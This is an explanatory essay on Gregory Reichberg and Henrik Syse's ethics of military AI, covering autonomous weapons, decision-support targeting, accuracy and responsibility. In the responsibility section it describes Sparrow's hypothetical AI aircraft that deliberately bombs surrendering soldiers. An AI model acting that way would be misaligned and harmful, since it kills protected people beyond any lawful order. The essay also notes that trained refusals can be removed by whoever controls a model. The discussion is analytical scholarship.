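# Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse on the ethics of AI in war

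## The two philosophers, their tradition and their work on military AI

Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse are philosophers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), an independent institute in Norway. They study the ethics of war, and in recent years part of that work has been on artificial intelligence in the armed forces. Their best-known joint text on the subject is a book chapter, *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (2021). It mostly surveys other people's arguments for and against weapons that attack without a human decision. Reichberg and Syse give their own views in the opening assumptions, in occasional replies to those arguments, and in the closing pages on the character of soldiers. Their second joint chapter, from 2024, is about soldiers who make decisions with advice from an AI system. Reichberg and Syse have also written about the political choice between banning autonomous weapons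 and regulating them.

Reichberg specializes in Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and in the history of ethical thinking about war. Cambridge University Press published his monograph *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace* in 2017, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* lists him among the scholars to read on the history of just war theory. From 2009 to 2012, according to PRIO, he directed the institute's centre in Cyprus, where he coordinated talks on a political settlement for the divided island, and he has led dialogue work involving Iran, Iraq and Lebanon.

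Syse came to PRIO in 1997, the year he received his doctorate. In *Henrik Syse, interviewed by Trond Bakkevig*, Bakkevig calls him the institute's first philosopher. His dissertation became the book *Natural Law, Religion, and Rights* (2007). He has been chief co-editor of the *Journal of Military Ethics* since 2009, and PRIO also lists part-time teaching at the Norwegian Defence University College. Outside the academy, he ran corporate governance at the arm of Norway's central bank that manages the country's sovereign wealth fund, and he sat on the Norwegian Nobel Committee from 2015 to 2020, the last four years as vice chair.

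Reichberg and Syse had worked together for well over a decade before the AI chapter. In *The Ethics of War* (2006), they and Endre Begby collected Western writing on the morality of war from Plato to Michael Walzer, with introductions that place each text in its period. They also edited a volume on nationalism and just war (2007) and, with Nicole Hartwell, one on the texts of the world's religions (2014). So when they write about robots, they tend to start by asking which older argument a new one repeats.

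### The just war tradition

The just war tradition is a body of moral thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight it. It is older than modern law. Just war thinkers stand between realists, who hold that morality does not apply once fighting starts, and pacifists, who hold that no war can meet the demands of morality. They try to justify some wars while limiting all of them.

They divide the subject into *jus ad bellum*, the moral conditions for going to war, and *jus in bello*, the moral limits on conduct within a war, such as sparing civilians. Aquinas wrote the classic short statement of *jus ad bellum*. He sets three requirements for a just war in the passage, which New Advent's *Question 40. War* reproduces in English.

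The first condition is authority. Only a sovereign may wage war, because the sovereign is responsible for the common good. A private person with a grievance can take it to a higher court, and may not summon the people to arms. The second is a just cause, by which Aquinas means that those under attack must deserve it "on account of some fault". His example, from Augustine, is a state that refuses to make amends for its subjects' wrongs or to return what it has seized. The third is a rightful intention, which means that those who fight must aim to advance good or avoid evil. A lawful ruler with a just cause can still wage an unlawful war if the motive is cruelty, vengeance or lust for power.

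Aquinas says less about conduct in Question 40, which contains no rule on sparing civilians. He asks whether ambushes are permissible and answers that a commander may hide his plans from the enemy but may never lie to him or break a promise to him, since some obligations hold even between enemies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual modern list of three principles for *jus in bello*. Discrimination requires soldiers to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality requires that the harm they foresee but do not intend be in proportion to the military advantage. Necessity requires them to use the least harmful means that will work.

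Later writers also lengthened the list for *jus ad bellum*, adding a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort to authority, cause and intention. The idea of a just cause has changed too. Aquinas thinks of war largely as the punishment of a wrong, whereas the mainstream modern view, which stays close to international law, allows states to fight only to defend themselves or others, or to stop atrocities. Anyone who appeals to "the tradition" therefore needs to say which period they mean.

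One modern dispute bears directly on AI, because whether it is fair for one side to send machines while the other sends people depends a good deal on who is right. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer defended the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in battle, whichever side's cause is just. Revisionist philosophers reject this and hold that a soldier who fights for a wrongful aim can do nothing right except lay down his weapons.

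### Natural law and virtue ethics

Two further ideas come with Aquinas. The first is natural law, the view that reason can know basic moral truths from human nature and its goods. If that is right, a rule against killing the innocent binds soldiers even if no treaty contains it, and people can recognise this without religious revelation. Aquinas's argument for his first condition is an example. He cites Scripture and a remark of Augustine's about the "natural order conducive to peace", but a reader who accepts neither authority can still follow his reasoning about courts, rulers and the common good. This helps explain how Reichberg can draw on a Catholic theologian and still expect secular colleagues and defence ministries to listen.

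Virtue ethics centres on stable traits of character rather than on rules or outcomes. It goes back to Aristotle, and the school of Aquinas carried it into Catholic moral thought, though Reichberg and Syse point out that Asian traditions have close parallels. They recommend it as the best way to approach the ethics of soldiers who work alongside AI because it is flexible. It focuses on the dispositions a person needs to fill a professional role well, and these can change with the unit, the battlefield and the equipment. Armed forces already train people this way, trying to form officers who have courage and prudence. Prudence, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the trained ability to judge rightly what to do in a particular situation.

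Aquinas combines the two ideas by using reason to identify the principle and prudence to judge what it requires in a particular situation. This approach has a drawback, because a legislator can write a rule into a treaty or a manual, and an engineer can at least try to write it into software, but neither can do that with a trait of character. Virtue ethics therefore has more to offer on training soldiers than on wording laws.

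### The Vatican conference and Reichberg's offices

The 2021 chapter appears in a book that grew out of a Vatican conference on robotics, AI and humanity. Two Vatican bodies, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, held the conference at the Casina Pio IV in Vatican City on 16 and 17 May 2019. The programme covered medicine, employment, transport, farming and armed conflict, and Gomes (2019), in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, mentions a discussion of "the changing character of warfare today". One speaker, Angela Kane of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, called for regulation of AI, including regulation against lethal autonomous weapons (VCDNP, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*).

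The Springer volume *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2021) came out of that meeting. Reichberg edited it with three others. Joachim von Braun, an economist, was president of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Margaret Archer, a sociologist, had been president of the social sciences academy until March 2019, and Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo was its chancellor, according to GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*. Reichberg and Syse's own chapter is in a part on militarized conflict, between one on the design of battlefield robots and one on AI and nuclear deterrence. Reichberg and Syse, unlike Kane, leave the law almost entirely aside. They mention the campaigns for a ban but confine themselves to ethics, because they hold that law starts from different principles and uses a different method.

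Reichberg has held two Vatican posts. Pope Francis appointed him to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences in 2016, and in January 2021 made him a consultor, or outside adviser, to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a Vatican department whose work includes migration, disarmament and economic justice. He was one of eighteen advisers and the only one from Scandinavia, and PRIO described his brief as disarmament, new military technologies and wider issues of war and peace. Consultors serve for five years. Reichberg is not on the dicastery's current list of consultors, which includes the people Pope Leo XIV appointed in August 2026. A biography at the Gibbons Institute, *Gregory M. Reichberg, Ph.D*, refers to the consultor role in the past tense but still calls him a member of the academy.

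Neither post turns his opinions into Church teaching. The academy is autonomous, though it exists to promote the social sciences "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church", according to its statutes as quoted in EWTN's *Pontifical Academy of Science*. Consultors comment on drafts and help to organise conferences, but the Vatican is free to ignore their advice. The posts do show that Reichberg has been heard in Rome on exactly these questions and knows the Church's debates on war from the inside.

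### Warring with Machines

Between the conference and the book, the two philosophers began a larger project, PRIO's *Warring with Machines*, with Reichberg as leader and Syse as a member. It ran from January 2020 to December 2023 with a grant from the Research Council of Norway. The project focused mainly on military personnel, at every level of command, who serve in combat alongside AI-enabled machines. Its members asked how such personnel can remain responsible moral agents, and even become better ones, as algorithms take over functions that only humans used to perform. They hoped to produce moral guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, and to influence both military teaching and the engineers who design the systems.

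The partner institutions were mostly universities, in Oslo, Agder, Munich and Notre Dame, but one was military, the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership at the US Naval Academy. Individual members also came from West Point, the US Air Force Academy, the US Naval War College and the Norwegian Defence University College, and one worked for the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. These connections gave the philosophers access to people who know how officers train and make decisions. They also fit the project's aim, which PRIO described as an ethical framework for "designing and implementing" military AI. That aim assumes that armed forces will use the technology, whereas a pacifist or a campaigner for a total ban would have begun with a different question.

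### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Reichberg and Syse call the lethal kind LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapons systems. They take much of their vocabulary from the American defence analyst Paul Scharre and stress that autonomy comes in degrees.

For Reichberg and Syse, someone always gives the machine its goal, and the machine is autonomous if it works out for itself how to reach that goal. It is not autonomous if an outside agent has fixed the steps in advance, as with a cruise missile that follows its program, however complicated the program is. They use this distinction to place weapons on a scale. Automatic weapons, at the bottom, react when something crosses a simple threshold, as an improvised explosive device does. Automated weapons follow complex rules, as a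 precision-guided munition does. Autonomous weapons pursue a goal and choose their own means. The example is the Israeli-made Harpy, which searches a given area for enemy radar installations and destroys those it finds, though nobody has picked out any particular installation beforehand.

Reichberg and Syse then add a warning about their own scale. People tend to call a machine autonomous when they cannot see how it works, and usually redescribe the same behaviour as merely automated once they understand its logic. Philosophers use autonomy in a different sense, to mean free will, and Reichberg and Syse think a machine can in all probability never have that, because its underlying architecture binds it. They therefore treat AI as a tool, "the most sophisticated tool yet devised by human beings", and trace responsibility for any wrong back to the humans who propose, design, operate or direct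 it. This is a starting assumption of the chapter, and they do not argue for it at length. They also assumed that machine intelligence would stay highly selective in what it can do for the foreseeable future, which has held up less well since 2021, but their point about responsibility does not depend on it.

Systems also differ in the human's place in what military writers call the loop, the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. With a human *in* the loop, the system may find a target and propose an attack, but a person must approve the attack before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the system can run through the whole cycle by itself while a person watches, and the attack goes ahead unless that person vetoes it. With the human *out* of the loop, a person only activates the weapon, which then carries out its task without reporting back.

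The scale and the loop measure different things, though they are easy to confuse. The scale describes how the machine works, and the loop describes what is left for a person to do. A roadside bomb that goes off when a vehicle passes over it is a crude weapon with no human in the loop, while a very sophisticated drone may still wait for an officer's approval before every shot. Reichberg and Syse also note that in, on and out of the loop are modes of operation and need not be kinds of machine, since the same weapon could run in any of them. Inspecting such a weapon might therefore show what it can do without showing whether a person will make the decision to fire.

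## A weapon that attacks without a human decision

The middle part of the 2021 chapter is about whether it can be right to let a weapon attack without a human decision. Reichberg and Syse report the case for autonomous weapons, four objections of principle, and some practical worries, but they do not say whether armies may use the weapons.

### The case in favour

The main argument for such a weapon is that a machine feels none of the fear, rage and hatred that push soldiers into shooting people they should spare. With the right programming, it would keep to the laws of war where a frightened soldier might not. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), adds that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, whereas a soldier who waits may die. Reichberg and Syse also say that a robot with precise aim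 could disable enemies whom a soldier under stress would kill.

Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in the Iraq war. About one in ten admitted mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report him. Because these figures are only about people, they show that there is room for improvement but cannot show that a robot would do better. Arkin is convinced that it could, but he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

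Reichberg and Syse credit the philosopher Bradley Strawser with a stronger claim, that using increasingly autonomous weapons may be a duty if they are likely to save lives. Strawser's 2010 argument was narrower. Erich Riesen explains in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, that Strawser held that a state fighting justly should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. It should therefore use remotely piloted drones instead of crewed aircraft if the drones do the job as well. Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override this duty.

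Riesen himself extends the duty to autonomous weapons, because soldiers also risk trauma and guilt, and such a weapon would spare them some of both. He requires the weapon to obey the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average, so his argument applies only if engineers can build one that does.

### Prudence and the will

Reichberg and Syse present the first objection as one that opponents make, but they write it largely in their own voice and cite Reichberg's book on Aquinas. In outline it is this:

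1. What a soldier ought to do depends on circumstances that nobody can fully know beforehand, including what the enemy, who has free will, decides to do.
2. Knowing the right principles is therefore not enough. The soldier also needs prudence.
3. Prudence requires a well-ordered will, meaning a settled desire for what is good.
4. A machine has no will.
5. So a machine cannot have prudence, and armies cannot trust it to take a soldier's place.

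The third premise comes from Aristotle. The intellect supplies a general truth, such as that one should never intentionally harm noncombatants. The will is drawn to particular things, and directs the soldier's attention to this person here, whom he does not want to harm. In a confused situation, a good will makes up for knowledge the soldier cannot have. Aquinas thought war was difficult enough to need its own kind of prudence, which he called *prudentia militaris* (military prudence).

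The premises, if true, show that machines lack a virtue. But the conclusion is about whether armies can trust a machine, which depends on what the machine would do. That conclusion follows only if a good will is necessary for judging reliably in new circumstances. Aristotle gives a reason to think that a good will can substitute for perfect knowledge, but he does not show that nothing else can. A machine with enough training might recognize the wounded man or the frightened child without wanting anything.

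The objection also compares the machine with a prudent soldier, and many soldiers are not prudent. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets the standard as doing better than the average human soldier, the comparison that matters to a civilian in the line of fire. In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) define practical wisdom as the ability to recognise and weigh what matters morally in a situation and then deliberate well about it. They are writing about soldiers, but their definition does not mention the will, and on a definition like theirs, a machine's lack of a will does not settle how well it could choose.

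Riesen thinks the whole question is empirical. People decide in advance what counts as surrender and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and engineers then find out whether the machine can apply those decisions reliably. An Aristotelian will answer that prudence is judgment about the case at hand, which nobody can exercise in advance. This is the strongest part of the objection, because when something happens that neither the rules nor the training covered, a good officer still wants to spare the innocent, while the machine's response depends on how its training happens to generalize.

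According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which rejects their argument, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser hold that deploying a machine that chose as well as a person would still be wrong, because it cannot act for the right reasons. Purves and Jenkins later raised a difficulty with this argument themselves. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker point out that such a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, the same concern would favour replacing them with machines.

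### Mercy and refusal

Opponents of the weapons also reject the view, which Reichberg and Syse trace to the Stoics, that emotion is mainly a hindrance. They argue that when a rule or an order is wrong for the situation, people often notice because they feel something, such as pity for an enemy whose death would achieve nothing, and that the feeling moves them to make an exception or disobey. In their view, a machine has no feelings, so it would follow the rule or order anyway, and if someone reprogrammed it to commit atrocities, nothing inside it would resist.

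Soldiers sometimes show this kind of mercy even at a distance. Rebera and Wood describe a case from 2023, when Ukrainian drone pilots had been hunting a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches. He came out with his hands up and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after their officers conferred, they used the drone to guide him into captivity. One pilot said afterwards, "even though he has killed our boys, I still felt sorry for him." A machine could follow a rule against attacking people who surrender, but the pilots had to decide whether Anitin was really surrendering.

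Emotion also does harm. In the data Arkin cites, angry soldiers and marines were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as calm ones. Opponents cannot show that removing emotion would make war worse without some reason to think that pity prevents more wrongs than anger causes, and a few moving stories are not enough to establish that.

The claim that a machine cannot refuse has become much less plausible since 2021, when Reichberg and Syse cited the philosophers Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to imagine a machine overriding its software. Reichberg and Syse also described two ways of building ethics into a robot. Engineers can program a moral theory into it as rules, but the robot then has to recognize which rule applies and, for example, that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier is not attacking him. Or the robot can learn good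 dispositions from experience, somewhat as children do. Reichberg and Syse thought this second method, or a mixture of the two, was still a long way off.

AI companies now use something close to that mixture on general-purpose language models. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the values and judgment it wants them to have. Anthropic writes that, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

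A refusal like this has some of what the objection says machines lack. The model can refuse an instruction from the people in charge of it, in a situation nobody wrote a specific rule for, and it can give a reason. But conscience involves more than this, since a soldier may be horrified by an order, feel remorse if he obeys it and face prison if he does not. Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything, and it has no liberty to lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recommends building military robots that can interpret and respond to human blame, but a robot could do that without feeling guilty.

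The most important practical difference is who controls the refusal. Anthropic trained it in, and whoever controls a model can train it out again and copy the result to every weapon in a fleet. A government can corrupt its soldiers' consciences too, but it has to work on many separate people, and some hold out. Anthropic's constitution also applies only to its general-access models, and the company has specialised models that do not fully fit it. A trained refusal therefore offers some protection against a wicked order, but much less against someone who can alter the model, which is the case Reichberg and Syse described.

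### Dignity and the armed turret

The third objection would apply even to a machine that never hit a civilian:

1. Killing in war respects the victim's dignity only if it takes place between persons, who belong to the same profession and know that each may kill the other.
2. A machine is not a person.
3. So killing by a machine's decision violates human dignity.

Johnson and Axinn compare the robot to "a high-tech mousetrap". Reichberg and Syse use the philosopher Thomas Nagel to explain the first premise. Nagel argued that even hostility in war is a relation between persons, because a soldier attacks his enemy as someone who is also trying to kill him. Skerker and colleagues doubt that Nagel helps, because they read him as concerned mostly with the person under attack. On their reading, an attacker respects that person by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as taking up arms.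 A machine that attacked only fighters might meet that standard.

Reichberg and Syse reply that the objection assumes a chivalrous kind of war. Many armies now see their enemies as terrorists or criminals rather than as equals. The objection would also apply to high-altitude bombing, roadside bombs and booby traps, which hardly anyone wants to ban merely because they are impersonal.

Their best reply uses Johnson and Axinn's own exception. Johnson and Axinn would forbid autonomous weapons that search for people to attack, but allow defensive ones. Suppose an army sets up an armed turret that fires on anyone who enters a zone, and announces the zone well in advance. The army can then assume that anyone who walks in is hostile, and the turret works like a more sophisticated electric fence.

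But the turret, like a hunting drone, kills without a human decision. If such a death is always an affront to dignity, a warning does not change that. If a warning does make it acceptable, then soldiers in any publicly known war have also been warned, because they know that the enemy may kill them once they step onto the battlefield. The whole battlefield is then an announced zone, and a machine may attack them anywhere on it.

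Johnson and Axinn could answer that people can avoid a marked zone but not a drone that comes looking for them. That difference is real, especially for conscripts, but it concerns whether the victim had a fair chance to avoid being killed. A human sniper who goes looking for people raises the same issue, so the difference does not help show that a machine's decision is an insult in itself. Reichberg and Syse's argument covers only combatants, and it assumes a machine that can tell who they are.

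The objection is also hard to reconcile with Reichberg and Syse's view that AI is a tool. Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of the argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, then whether using it shows disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Anyone who thinks of AI as a tool therefore has to explain why killing people with it is disrespectful when killing them with a missile is not.

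Skerker and colleagues argue that people who enlist give up their right not to be attacked, but that this permits attacks only by opponents who can have duties, which requires understanding the value of a human life. A commander cannot pass this permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. Guns and missiles do not raise this problem because a person chooses the target. By this reasoning the turret is also wrong, since announcing the zone does not make the turret capable of having duties. Their argument is more consistent than Johnson and Axinn's position, but it relies on the moral equality of combatants, and Skerker and colleagues do not expect to convince people who reject that premise.

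Even if autonomous weapons violate human dignity, that might not settle whether an army should use them. Leonard Kahn makes this point in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), a collection that Lucas, Syse and colleagues edited for PRIO's Warring with Machines project. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while the officer's very advanced machines would reliably spare them. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities, because protecting civilians matters more than avoiding an insult to enemy soldiers. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but advises its other supporters not to rely on dignity alone, since other weapons violate it too.

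### Shared risk

The fourth objection concerns what gives soldiers a licence to kill at all. If combatants are moral equals, as Walzer holds, a soldier cannot justify killing an enemy by pointing to the enemy's guilt, because both are obeying their leaders. The legal scholar Paul Kahn finds the justification in self-defence:

1. Soldiers may kill each other because each puts the other in danger.
2. An army that fights only with machines puts none of its own soldiers in danger.
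3. So that army loses its right to kill enemy soldiers.

Arkin answers that robots will one day fight only robots. Reichberg and Syse doubt that this would make war bloodless. Unless both sides agree in advance to surrender if their robots lose, the losing side's people will fight on against the winner's machines, and again only one side's people will be at risk.

Critics of moral equality reject the first premise. They think the right to kill comes from having a just cause, so the just side may keep its soldiers as safe as it can, provided its machines attack only combatants. In most wars, though, both sides think their cause is just. The military ethicist James Cook offers a reply that keeps moral equality. He thinks people should stop romanticising risk and death in war, and that an army may protect its soldiers if it has the means.

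Rebera and Wood point out an odd consequence of Kahn's view. Armies always try to reduce the danger to their own side, so if shared danger makes killing legitimate, every army is trying to bring about conditions in which it may no longer fight. They also discuss soldiers fleeing in disorder, who cannot shoot back at that moment but can regroup. Until these soldiers surrender, the enemy may lawfully attack them. A right to kill in war therefore cannot depend on equal danger at every moment. Kahn's argument applies more naturally to a war in which one side can never hurt the other.

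Risk also matters to virtue. Sparrow has argued that remote drone pilots have little use for courage, loyalty, honour or mercy, and others conclude that clear rules would serve these pilots better than virtues. Rebera and Wood think this exaggerates the change. A pilot far from danger may still need the courage to resist pressure and act rightly, and some drone pilots in Ukraine are in mortal danger themselves. Safety mostly gives soldiers more time to think, so others can fairly expect better decisions from them.

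That works well for drone pilots but only partly for autonomous weapons, although Rebera and Wood discuss the two together. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon from a safe place can think carefully beforehand. But if the weapon then attacks without a human decision, nobody can hesitate when the target is surrendering.

### Accuracy, unpredictability and hacking

Reichberg and Syse treat a further group of objections as practical because better technology might answer most of them. A few are about politics, such as the claim that these weapons make war more likely.

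The first practical problem is telling fighters from civilians. Irregular fighters often dress as civilians, and in 2021 Reichberg and Syse wrote that machines were largely unable to tell whether a person was angry or afraid. Sharkey describes harder cases, such as insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles. She also reports that, under Red Cross guidance, civilians become legitimate targets only if their actions do enough harm, cause it directly and are meant to help one side in the conflict. Critics of the weapons doubted that anyone could turn such guidance into unambiguous rules for a computer.

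That doubt is much weaker in 2026, because general AI models can interpret an image and apply guidance written in ordinary language, without anyone first turning all of it into code. This does not show that they can do so reliably in smoke and against enemies who are trying to deceive them. One military reason for autonomy is that communications fail in battle, and a weapon that has lost its link must rely on a model that fits on board.

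The concern about unpredictability still holds, for a somewhat different reason. Reichberg and Syse described programs with millions of lines of code that no single programmer understood, whose parts might interact in untested ways, possibly causing large-scale friendly fire. The behaviour of today's models comes mostly from training, and their developers cannot predict how a model will respond to every new situation. Testing helps, but an enemy has an incentive to create situations that the testers did not think of.

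Hackers could also get into a weapon's software and turn the weapon against civilians, a risk no army can rule out. An autonomous weapon has no human in the loop who might notice that something was wrong and stop the attack.

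## A soldier who decides on an AI system's advice

Much military AI sorts images, tracks vehicles and suggests what to attack, and then a person decides. Military writers call such software a decision-support system. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reports from war zones show armed forces increasingly building these systems into their decisions about the use of force. The objections in principle to autonomous weapons seem not to apply here, because a human being with a will, feelings and a conscience approves each attack.

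Reichberg and Syse think the moral problems change, rather than disappear, when a soldier decides on an AI system's advice. Their 2021 chapter was mostly about weapons, but they ended it by warning that the debate about autonomous robots was distracting people from what AI does to the soldiers who use it. They wrote that research on soldiers' moral character had not kept up with the technology. In *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* (2024), they address targeting advice directly. They accept that the advice makes targeting notably more efficient, but they name five problems with using it.

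AI systems can also give advice long before anyone picks a target. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (Cole, Howard and colleagues, 2024), a PRIO paper which Reichberg wrote with five others, covers the use of AI in intelligence gathering, command and control, and the operation of weapons. An officer may therefore receive a recommendation based on data that another system has already selected.

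### Five problems with a machine's advice

The five problems are overfitting, classification, information overload, automation bias and automation complacency. All of them are familiar outside the military.

Overfitting happens when a model learns accidental features of its training data along with the real pattern. Suppose engineers train a system to identify fighters using footage from one valley, where most fighters happen to drive white pickup trucks. The system may do very well on more footage from that valley but mistake farmers in the next province for fighters because they drive white pickups too.

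Classification means sorting what the system observes into categories, such as tank or lorry, fighter or civilian. A tank is fairly easy to recognise from the air, but whether someone is a fighter depends on what that person is doing and why, which a camera may not record. Even a correct label can mislead. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells Paul Scharre's story of a girl of five or six who approached his sniper team in Afghanistan in 2004 with some goats, acting as a lookout for the Taliban. Scharre notes that she was legally a combatant, yet nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

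Overload occurs when people receive more information than they can examine in the time they have. Armies buy software partly to relieve it, but the software can produce suggestions much faster than anyone can check them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Automation complacency is a lapse of attention, in which an operator stops looking for contrary evidence because the system has usually been right. Complacency can get worse as a system improves, since its mistakes become rare enough to forget about.

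### What "95 percent accurate" means

An invented example shows how these problems combine. A town has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. A system flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 people, so it is 95 percent accurate. A hurried officer hears that figure and concludes that anyone on the list is 95 percent likely to be a fighter. But only 95 of the 590 people on the list, or about 16 percent, are fighters. The officer has confused the share of fighters whom the system flags with the share of flagged people who are fighters. If he orders attacks on everyone on the list, about five of every six people he attacks will be civilians.

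The mistake is easy to make because the officer would be right in some places. If half of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same system would flag 4,750 fighters and 250 civilians, and 95 percent of its flags would be correct. A manufacturer that tests its product on equal numbers of fighters and civilians will get that result. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide, since a system that flagged nobody in the original town would be 99 percent accurate.

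The flags are still useful because they raise the chance that a given person is a fighter from one in a hundred to about one in six. That justifies a closer look, but it does not justify shooting. A second check with the same error rates, making its mistakes independently of the first, would leave about 90 fighters and 25 civilians on the list, so 78 percent of the remaining flags would be right. An officer who watches the same footage already knowing the machine's answer is not an independent check. He also has 590 cases to review, which would take nearly ten hours at a minute each.

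### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Suppose the officer approves an attack on one of the 495 civilians. If AI is only a tool, as Reichberg and Syse assume, he cannot excuse himself by saying that the computer decided. But their view does not determine how to divide responsibility among the people behind the system, or whether any of them deserves blame.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Sparrow imagined an aircraft run by AI that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The designers built it to learn and to act in ways they could not predict. The commander sent it out but did not control what it attacked. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because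 respect for the enemy's life demands it and the relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He concludes that it is wrong for armies to use weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, a problem known as a responsibility gap.

Sparrow's argument depends on designers and commanders losing responsibility as the machine comes to act for its own reasons. If AI is a tool, it has no reasons of its own, and the argument fails. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) give a reply that works even if AI is not a tool. Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller answer that the adults who arm and lead child soldiers are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. The same goes for anyone who sends out a machine that is nearly, but not fully, competent to choose.

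Simpson and Müller concede a smaller gap, which concerns blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which takes account of cost, usefulness and risk. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being at fault. A company that sells a malaria drug is responsible for the hallucinations it knows the drug can cause, but it may not be to blame if they are as rare as the standard requires.

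In the invented town, an army that has accepted a 5 percent error rate cannot call the 495 wrong flags a malfunction. The people who accepted that rate, and those who gave one officer 590 names to review, could have calculated how many flags would be wrong. If they did not, they may be more to blame than the officer. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also looks for responsibility along the chain of command.

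Reichberg and Syse describe the unpredictability of large programs in their own chapter, and it is a harder test for the tool claim. If nobody could have foreseen a particular failure, nobody is to blame for not foreseeing it. But people can still be to blame for using a system they know is unpredictable where lives depend on it. The claim about responsibility therefore holds if it means that someone must always answer for the decision to use the system, rather than that someone is guilty of every wrongful death.

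This conclusion does not require AI to be a tool, which matters because Reichberg and Syse themselves qualify that view. At the end of the 2021 chapter, they write that a soldier working with AI is not only a user with a tool, since the system can make decisions of its own that seem better than the soldier's.

Sparrow expected that requiring human approval would avoid the gap for a while, until the speed of battle made the human a handicap. With decision support, the problem can arise earlier, while the human is still involved but adds little. *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes the related argument that these systems, despite their reputation for objectivity, could weaken soldiers' moral responsibility through peer pressure and de-skilling.

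### De-skilling, rules and virtues

De-skilling is the loss of a human skill that people stop practicing because a machine does the work. Reichberg and Syse fear that soldiers will leave prudence to AI systems and gradually lose it. An officer who has only ever approved lists of targets may miss a problem that a predecessor who spent years studying footage might have sensed.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor had already applied the idea to military ethics in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), where she saw a risk of moral de-skilling even with humans on the loop as supervisors. In her later work, as Hovd reports, she argued that nobody can acquire military virtues in a classroom or a simulator, because only war gives the necessary practice. Since a supervisor should have more practical wisdom than the one supervised, she asked what wisdom people who had never fought could offer their machines.

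Marcus Schulzke thinks the new weapons require more reliance on rules. Reichberg and Syse take his reason to be that machines can follow rules but cannot have virtues. They reply that virtue now matters more, because AI is putting the competence of human soldiers under great pressure. This does not answer Schulzke's best argument, which is about the humans. As Rebera and Wood reconstruct it, rules make soldiers' conduct more uniform and easier to check afterwards, and people who operate weapons from a safe distance have time to apply demanding rules. An army could, for example, forbid any attack on a flagged person without independent evidence, which would have stopped the hurried officer whatever his character.

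Rebera and Wood answer that rules are clear mainly in easy cases, where a virtuous person would also know what to do. In hard cases someone has to interpret the rules. For example, a soldier needs practical wisdom to decide whether a second drone video counts as independent evidence if another AI system selected it. But Rebera and Wood point out that people need practical wisdom to apply any moral theory, including one based on rules, so this need doesn't specially support virtue ethics. They seem right. Reichberg and Syse can still insist that armies must train judgment, but they have not shown that rules should matter less.

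Rebera and Wood are also more specific about what to train. Soldiers need the habit of watching critically for a system's limits. They also need to be fair to human witnesses, because someone who trusts an algorithm too much may dismiss what a subordinate has seen.

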